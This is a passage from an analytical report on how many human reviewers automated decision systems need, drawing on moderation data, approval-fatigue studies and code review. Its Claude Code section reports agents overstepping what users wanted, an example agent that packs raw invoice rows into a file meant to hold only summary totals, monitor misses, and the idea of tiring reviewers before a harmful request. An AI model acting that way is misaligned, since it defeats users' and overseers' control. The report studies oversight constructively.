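Adding up a platform's moderator counts for each language doesn't give the number of people. A platform may count a moderator once for each language the person speaks, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) point out in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. X, formerly Twitter, reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese teams also cover content from outside the EU.

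Some of these teams are too small to be available at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position day and night takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, and more with holidays. Meta had three reviewers for Estonian and one for Maltese. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no dedicated Maltese moderators. Posts in such languages may not fill one person's day, but an urgent one can still arrive at 3 a.m. An organisation whose agent serves customers in five languages faces the same minimum for each language, unless reviewers can rely on translation.

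*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language and finds large disparities. Users posted 92,000 tweets a day in Bulgarian, and X had one moderator for the language, according to The Media Leader. X had about as many moderators for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts. A person reviewing 200 items a day could read 0.2% of the Bulgarian tweets. Most tweets need no review, so this percentage doesn't measure overload, but the contrast with Italian suggests that X did not staff by workload.

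### Dividing decisions by moderators

TikTok publishes enough data for a rough estimate of removals per moderator. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators, according to Social Media Today. Over 125 working days, the removals that involved a person come to 13 per moderator per day. Counting all removals gives 223, which is close to Barrett's 200 only by coincidence, because software made most of these decisions alone.

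Thirteen is far below the number of decisions a moderator makes in a day, because it leaves out posts that people reviewed and left up, appeals, and checks on the software's decisions. Appeals alone can be a large part of the work. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users filed 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary content and another 1.94 million over posts they had reported but Facebook had left up. Together these nearly equal the 4.46 million removals that involved people. Meta doesn't report how many appeals a person decided, and the median response took under an hour, so software may have handled many of them.

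The total also depends on what a platform chooses to count. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half was about 112 million, partly because TikTok included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Dividing both totals by the number of moderators would make each moderator appear about four times as productive in the second half.

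Trujillo and colleagues found more discrepancies between two official records of the same activity. Platforms send a statement to a public database for each decision that affects a user, and they also publish half-yearly totals. For the second half of 2025, TikTok's database entries show 169 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, while its published total was 259 million. LinkedIn had 150,000 in the database and 4.01 million in its report.

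The label "automated" is no more reliable. In the database, Facebook and Instagram classified none of their decisions as fully automated, although Meta's reports described extensive automation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual even though it made them almost instantly. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million earlier entries, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, but also found inconsistencies in the platforms' reporting.

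For an organisation that runs its own agents, the useful denominator is the number of items each reviewer opened, whatever the decision. Most review software can record this number, which would show whether a reviewer approved 13 decisions because the day was quiet or because the other 200 needed rejecting.

### What a reported error rate covers

In their reports for the second half of 2025, most platforms gave their moderation software near-perfect scores. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 (the share of all judgements that are right), a precision of 0.96 (the share of flagged items that break a rule) and a recall of 0.52 (the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches).

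These scores fit together because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22. It would still be right about 99.95% of the million posts, which rounds to an accuracy of 1.00. If fraud is rare, a refund agent that is "99% accurate" could likewise be wrong about most fraudulent claims. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements, so it may have measured the two in different ways.

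TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct, according to Social Media Today. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 105 million automated removals in six months, about 2.5 million of them were wrong.

Meta uses another measure, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for ordinary Facebook content it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with German at 18.5% and Italian at 23.1%. The overall rate was lower than the rate for any language, probably because it includes account closures, which are rarely reversed. Facebook closed 105 million accounts automatically in the half-year, mostly for what it calls account integrity. The overall rate would therefore not reveal a problem with Italian posts.

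Reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes because, as Meta says, some reversed decisions were not errors and some errors are never reversed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts almost 50 million reversals across all platforms, but nobody knows how many people with an equally good case didn't complain.

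The choice of denominator can make almost any error rate look small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the company's wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company removed less than 1% of content for breaking its rules. If both figures were at their upper limits, one removal in ten would be a mistake, the same rate Zuckerberg admitted to in 2018.

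### An hour of distressing material

The staffing identity treats every reviewer hour as equal. That assumption fails most clearly in content moderation, because some of the material harms the people who review it. Moderators watch beheadings and the sexual abuse of children. Drawing on interviews with former moderators, Barrett concluded that the work leaves many of them emotionally debilitated. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to past and present moderators, with at least $1,000 each for more than 11,000 people, according to MediaPost's *Social Media Companies Must Revamp Inadequate Content Policies*.

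This is good evidence that the harm is real, but it doesn't establish a safe limit. Interviews with people who have left a job can't show how common the harm is among those who stayed, and a settlement that pays everyone a minimum doesn't show how many fell ill. Barrett urged the companies to sponsor research because they did not understand the precise risks well enough. Meta's 2025 report describes counselling and a 24-hour support programme for reviewers, but gives no figures for quotas, shift lengths, sick leave or staff turnover, so outsiders can't use it to test whether moderators with higher quotas make more mistakes or leave sooner. The daily limits on cervical slides don't provide a safe limit for moderators either, because they protect accuracy on repetitive work and don't address distress.

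An hour of routine checking makes a reviewer tired, and the tiredness mostly goes away with a break or a night's sleep. Distress can last into later days, so the effect of one more hour depends on what the same person has already seen. Sharing the hours among more people doesn't change the total but may reduce the harm. A planner can handle this with a second constraint:

staff needed = the larger of (total review hours ÷ productive hours per person) and (hours of distressing material ÷ daily limit per person)

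Suppose a team has 200 hours of review a day, 60 of which involve distressing material. If each person does 5 productive hours, the team needs 40 people. If the organisation limits each person to one hour of distressing material a day, it needs 60 people and has to find other work for part of their time. It could stay at 40 by having 12 specialists review only the distressing cases, which is cheaper but probably worse for the specialists. The one-hour limit is only an example, and an organisation would have to set its own with medical advice and watch for signs that it is too high.

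Most agent decisions involve less distressing material than content moderators see. But an agent that sorts abuse complaints or answers messages from people in crisis will pass its hardest cases to a reviewer, so the reviewer's cases will be more distressing than the agent's average.

### Sampling instead of reviewing everything

The number of decisions that an organisation must sample to estimate its agent's error rate is approximately

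n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. (At that level, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range that contains the true rate.) To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, p is 0.01 and d is 0.002:

n = 3.8416 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 9,500

At 4 minutes each, these reviews take about 634 hours. The shop in the first worked example, with 2.7 reviewers checking 200 decisions a day, would finish in 48 days. A single day's 200 checks would give a much less precise estimate, because two errors in 200 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Halving the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points requires four times as many reviews, about 38,000.

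A small batch needs fewer checks. For N decisions, the organisation can divide the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1) ÷ N, so a million decisions need a sample of about 9,400, and 10,000 need about 4,900. But the organisation needs a separate sample for each group whose error rate it wants to measure. A platform that wanted this precision in all 24 official EU languages would have to review about 228,000 items.

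The sample has to be random. In 2017 ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions, chosen from more than 900 that readers thought were wrong, and Facebook admitted to mistakes in 22. Barrett calls this 45% error rate remarkable even for such a sample. It can't be compared with Zuckerberg's one in ten, because readers had sent in the cases that looked worst. The sample must also include decisions to do nothing, such as refusing a refund.

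Careless checking can make the estimated error rate useless. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers misjudge 10% of the cases they check, whether the agent was right or wrong. They will correctly mark 0.9% of all decisions as errors and wrongly mark another 9.9%, so the agent will appear to be wrong 10.8% of the time. Reviewers who work at a moderator's pace of a minute or so per item may therefore be unable to measure a 1% error rate, however many items they check. It would be better to give them ample time and have a second person check everything they mark as wrong.

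Even a perfect sample of 9,500 from a million decisions would catch only about 95 of 10,000 errors. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, 9,500 random checks have only a 9% chance of including even one. Reviewers therefore need to approve potentially catastrophic decisions beforehand, whatever the sampled error rate.

Sampling prevents errors only when someone uses the results to change the system. X's *DSA Transparency Report* says that before each new algorithm launches, people review a statistically significant sample of its decisions, item by item. Meta first has a new tool record its decisions without carrying them out, and reviewers judge them. After launch, Meta investigates a tool with unusual numbers of appeals or reversals, and may withdraw it. An organisation could test a new refund agent before launch as Meta does, having it record its decisions for a few weeks while staff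 make the real ones. This would also give the organisation a first estimate of how many decisions reviewers will have to handle.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms now employ far fewer moderators in Europe than they used to. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 two years later, a fall of 41%, although it added 64 in the latest half-year. According to Social Media Today, Meta had about 7,700 in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report. The publication suggests that the drop may be part of Meta's plan to replace human moderators with AI.

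The companies say that the newer systems are more accurate, and TikTok can point to its 97.6% figure. Replacing moderators also spares them the distressing material. One argument against replacing them comes from 2020, when the pandemic sent moderators home and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter relied more on automation. All three warned that the software would make more mistakes. Facebook's system for preventing profiteering on medical supplies then flagged volunteers making masks for doctors and nurses. Those systems are now very old by AI standards, so the episode is weak evidence about current ones.

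More recent complaints concern harmful posts that stay up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed where they had left reported hate speech online, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The cases ran from April 2025 to March 2026. People bring disputes when they feel sure the platform was wrong, so the 70% isn't an error rate, and it doesn't separate decisions by software from decisions by people. Meta has reported that its false positives rose by over 100%, while its other mistake rates stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025.

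The published counts can't settle the argument. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, reports of terror-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38%, and reports of child sexual exploitation by about 22%. On Facebook, reports of hate speech fell by about 19% and reports of bullying by about 30%. Meta's moderators work on both platforms, so the staff cuts can't easily explain changes in opposite directions. Changes in the rules or in how people use the platforms could have affected the number of reports on either one.

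A fairer test would have careful human reviewers judge random samples of decisions from before and after the cuts, under the same rules. Meta may be moving away from such checks, since it plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the AI that measures violations misses the same content as the AI that removes posts, the reported rate will be too low. An organisation that replaces its agent's reviewers with another AI system runs the same risk, and should keep enough people to judge a random sample without seeing either system's answer.

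## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, and each such request is called a permission prompt. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default instead. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the actions that could do damage and allows or blocks them.

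To support the change, the company measured what share of dangerous commands people stop at permission prompts. This is a detection rate, the share of wrong or dangerous decisions that a reviewer catches. The staffing identity does not include a detection rate.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

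The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and they rejected 6 that it allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

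Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 50,000 prompts to catch those six.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session: about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than following the same people as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

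With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about 2 percentage points. It is much less certain how well the figure describes programmers at work. The project was artificial, so the testers had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and people probably read more carefully when their own code is at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to change its product's default.

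A catch rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, since a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, gives both rates for the automated check. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

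In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In a later announcement, it still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

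Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

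For staffing, the false-alarm rate can matter as much as the catch rate. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, which alone would wrongly stop 8.5% of actions, and then has the model reason about whatever the filter flagged. If a company sent every false alarm to a person, 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce 850 reviews with the quick filter alone, or 57 hours of work at 4 minutes each. Adding the second stage would reduce that to 40 reviews, or less than 3 hours. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so auto mode needs even less human time. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

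### How people avoid the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier account put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% of users had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

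Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of damage that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

A company can therefore overestimate how much review it has. If its policy requires programmers to approve every shell command, a planner may assume that this work needs no extra staff. The programmers' settings files would show how many commands run without anyone seeing them.

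### Fewer and larger decisions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. A plan describes a whole piece of work before Claude starts, so the user can see what the steps are for. A prompt shows one command, often while the user is busy with something else.

This suggests that a company might get better review by asking for fewer, larger decisions. Forty prompts at 15 seconds each take ten minutes, which a programmer could instead spend reading one plan properly. After that, the agent could stop only before actions that are hard to undo, which made up 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's log study.

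But the rejection rates don't prove that people examine plans more carefully. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as using the wrong database or doing more than they wanted. Most single commands are harmless, so a good reviewer should approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of prompts, while a reviewer who rejects 3% at random catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. The experiment planted dangerous commands in prompts but not in plans, so it can't show whether people would have caught more of them in plans.

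Approving a plan also doesn't cover what the agent decides later. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the user's instruction and the earlier steps.

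Hossain and colleagues tested how much of this background a reviewer needs. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column below is an hour divided by the median time per decision.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
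| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 221 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 154 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 93 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 108 |

The consequence screen would show, for example, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Its advantage over the full log could be chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The gap between the short description and the full log is much larger. Reviewers took more than twice as long with the log and rated the work considerably more demanding.

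Volunteers who saw only a short description still caught 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of the testers in Claude Code. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, so they kept looking for problems. Reviewing was also the volunteers' whole task, while the testers were trying to write software. A company that tests its reviewers on a batch with many unsafe requests should therefore expect them to catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

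### A formula for a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation, described at the start, turns approval fatigue into a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, load − capacity))

The load is the number of reviews the person has already done, the slope is 0.02, and r_min, the lowest reliability, is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action at a load of 35 is 1 − 0.02 × 10, or 80%. The chance falls to its minimum of 20% at a load of 65.

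With that capacity, the best policy missed 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when a single reviewer saw all 125 actions. The 42% includes dangerous actions that the software allowed without asking anyone. With a capacity of 10, the best policy missed 56% and full review missed 69%.

These results depend on there being only one reviewer. The same formula gives a very different picture if several people with a capacity of 25 share the 125 actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue:

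| Reviewers | Actions each | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 52% |
| 2 | 62 or 63 | 23% |
| 3 | 41 or 42 | 7% |
| 4 | 31 or 32 | 1% |
| 5 | 25 | 0% |

So more review makes the system less safe only when the number of reviewers stays fixed. The 52% for one person is lower than Turan's 57%, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in Turan's list. If software could put all 83 dangerous actions first, a single reviewer who checked everything would miss only 37% of them. The model also implies that an attacker could tire a reviewer with harmless requests before making a harmful one.

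This table doesn't justify hiring five people, because the curve is only assumed. The formula doesn't account for recovery after a break, and it assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, whereas the Claude Code testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. An organisation that measures its own curve can still use the table as a template by substituting that curve for Turan's and repeating the calculation.

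### When reviewers disagree about what is dangerous

The model also requires each action to be labelled as dangerous or not. Turan labelled all 125 actions alone, and the majority label from the three AI personas matched Turan's for 74% of them. So for about one action in four, what counts as a miss depends on whose labels the planner uses.

The personas' kappa of 0.52 comes from a formula that corrects for lucky matches:

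κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would match 40% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means they matched about 71% of the time. The cautious persona and the one that was strict about compliance agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona agreed less with each of them, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.47. This is roughly what one would expect from raters who recognise the same risks but tolerate different amounts of risk. But AI personas may not disagree in the way that people do.

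Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about matters such as allergies and high doses, and researchers have studied whether doctors were right to dismiss the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the studies that reported agreement between raters, who mostly used explicit criteria, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

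Reviewers can disagree even when they share criteria. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each kind of alert and then judge 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. Their kappa was 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately. Over 90% of the responses fell into one category, which makes chance agreement high, so a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. Before an organisation measures its reviewers' detection rate, it should have two people label the test cases separately and then resolve their disagreements.

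### Software that allows for tired people

Turan's idea comes from research on learning to defer, which means training software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The software passes a case on when the person is more likely to be right. Software with an 80% chance of being right should defer to a fresh reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but not to the same reviewer late in the day, when their accuracy has fallen to 70%.

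Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that reviewers improve during a warm-up, reach a peak and then decline along an S-shaped curve. Their software learns when to defer to the reviewer while keeping the reviewer's share of the work within set limits. They tested it on sorting images, with simulated reviewers, against four methods that ignore fatigue. Its advantage over the best of these depended largely on how fast the reviewer tired. Averaged over every division of work between reviewer and software, it gained 0.8 percentage points of accuracy when the reviewer stayed accurate and 5 points when the reviewer tired quickly. They also count every case as equally tiring, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

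Other methods start from a fixed workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to assign alerts about possible fraud to a team of analysts. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to get a given alert right. A second program then assigns the alerts to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Without limits, an analyst who was better than everyone else would get all the work. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

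This method could help an organisation use its staff better, but the organisation has to supply the limit on how many alerts one analyst can handle. Alves and colleagues allow that limit to change from day to day, which is useful when people are ill or on holiday.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, avoid assuming a particular fatigue curve by having the software track each person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They too tested it on simulated experts, though some of these were based on the changing accuracy of real people who had labelled images. The software can update a person's record only when someone later verifies the answer, which rarely happens with permission prompts. If a programmer approves a command and nothing visibly breaks, nobody finds out whether the approval was careful.

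### Whether reviewers really decline

The evidence on people is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' success at finding cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

A much larger study of real screening found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts in England who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Between the first woman and the 200th, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the time they took per woman fell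 from 74 seconds to 55.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a decline partly because their participants knew that missing a cancer in an experiment would hurt nobody. The Claude Code testers may have done poorly partly for the same reason. Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain their results, because the experts stayed alert even though screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in 100.

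But the experts had trained for this one task, and they chose their own pace and breaks. A programmer has to judge commands in between other work, whenever the agent asks for permission. An organisation that made review a separate job and let reviewers set their own pace might therefore see a smaller decline than one that relies on prompts to busy programmers. Nobody appears to have tested this with agent decisions.

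### Repeated alerts in clinics

Doctors who get computer alerts while treating patients are closer to the programmer's situation. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about one reminder in five and almost none of the drug warnings.

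Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept a given reminder. If this pattern held, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

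The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. Clinicians also didn't gradually stop responding to new reminders over the following months, though only six reminders were suitable for that test. These results don't fit well with a model like Turan's, in which every review tires the reviewer equally. They suggest that planners should also look at how many requests a person faces at once and how many repeat something the person has already decided. But the study compared clinicians' averages, so it couldn't detect someone getting tired within a day.

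Repeated prompts may be the easiest to remove. Once a clinician had dismissed a reminder, later copies for the same patient were dismissed 88% of the time. Similarly, a programmer who has approved the command that runs a project's tests could approve it for the rest of the day. The approval has to cover only that exact command, because allowing all Python scripts would also remove the prompts for dangerous ones.

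Ancker and colleagues did not check whether the clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts. Park and colleagues did, and their study shows how much a response rate can differ from a detection rate. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the 382 alerts, but only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and the panel judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Yet the doctors heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, a detection rate of 46%.

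The researchers had chosen these alerts because doctors often override them, so the 46% may not apply to other alerts. Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and raters judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For the same reason, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. The same caution applies to a company's 97% approval rate for permission prompts and to silent approvals in code review.

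### Measuring capacity by what reviewers catch

In the volunteer experiment, a reviewer who saw the short description could make 221 decisions an hour and would approve 55 of every 100 unsafe requests. A reviewer who saw the consequence screen could make 108 decisions an hour and would approve 24 of every 100. A manager who judged reviewers by speed would favour the short description, the worst approval screen in the experiment, because its reviewers would seem to be doing twice as much work.

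Slowness is no proof of care either, since the mammography experts became faster without missing more cancers. The organisation therefore has to set a minimum detection rate and find the largest number of reviews at which its people still reach it. Staffing then has two constraints:

reviewers needed = the larger of (review hours ÷ productive hours per person) and (decisions ÷ capacity per person)

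Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts a day and each takes 16 seconds to review, for a total of about 4.5 hours. One person with 5 productive hours could review them all if their attention held. If tests show that detection falls below the minimum after 50 prompts, the organisation needs 20 people, each reviewing for under 15 minutes a day and spending the rest of the day on other work. Fewer people could manage if a break restored their attention, but the organisation would have to test that too.

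For these tests, the organisation can plant errors in the queue by changing only a prompt's text, so that approving it does no harm. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 planted errors. Comparing reviewers' first 50 prompts with their later ones takes 61 in each group, or 122 in total. If one prompt in 50 is planted, a team that handles 1,000 prompts a day will see 20 planted errors a day and can finish in a little over six working days, provided the errors are split evenly between the two groups. A separate estimate for each reviewer would take much longer. The organisation also has to count how many harmless requests reviewers reject, because a reviewer could pass the test by rejecting nearly everything.

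One in 50 is probably far more than the real share of dangerous requests. Reviewers who keep finding planted requests may become more alert, so the measured catch rate is likely to be somewhat too high. Planting fewer would make the test more realistic but slower.

The test may also show that no workload is low enough for reviewers to meet the minimum catch rate. If the minimum is 80% and fresh reviewers catch 17%, as the Claude Code testers did early in their sessions, their capacity at that standard is zero. Even if reviewers' mistakes were independent, it would take nine people checking each command to reach 80%. An organisation with that result should change what the prompts show, or automate most of the decisions, before it hires anyone.

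## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Even when people approve an agent's commands one at a time, its finished code still goes into a pull request for code review. A colleague reads the proposed change, asks for corrections if necessary and approves it, and somebody then merges it into the main copy of the program. One pull request can represent about ninety tool calls, which makes it an attractive unit for counting decisions.

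In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, long enough to show how review changed as the number of merged pull requests rose.

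### Separating AI from everything else

The developers started using AI in different months. He and colleagues could therefore compare each developer's output before and after that date, and set the change against what colleagues did in the same month. In its simplest form, their preferred model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β × Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t. αᵢ is how productive that developer usually is, and γₜ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure from the new target. Adopted switches from 0 to 1 when the developer first uses AI, β is the size of the resulting change, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI is 25%, not 50%.

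The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to about 46%. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, so He and colleagues can't say how much of it AI caused. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, some of which could be due to chance.

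For staffing, the cause matters less than it does for judging the tools. Somebody has to review the extra pull requests, whatever produced them.

### Where the extra reviews went

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of developers reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

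Human reviews also became thinner. He and colleagues separate reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which nobody did. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle, on the assumption that they describe the same months as the growth in volume:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
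|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each made about as many commented reviews as before and twice as many silent approvals. This matches the direct measurements by He and colleagues, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silently approving roughly twice as many as before. Silent approvals rose sharply in number but remained about half of all pull requests.

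To keep each reviewer's load constant, the company would have needed 3.1 times as many reviewers. A team that started with 100 would need 310, but at this company's rate of growth it would have 150, leaving it 160 short. If people reviewed only 68% of the changes, rather than 89%, the team would need 237 (310 × 68 ÷ 89). It would still be 87 short, a gap the company in effect closed by having each person review more. The reviewers were also its programmers, so any extra hours they spent on review would have come out of the time for writing the code that the target rewarded.

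The review figures are before-and-after totals for one company, without the comparison group that supports the productivity estimates. Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter from public AI research projects on GitHub. The share reviewed by a person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it probably came from a few very prolific ones. People who ran fleets of agents had under 30% of their pull requests reviewed, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

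### Whether the lost review mattered

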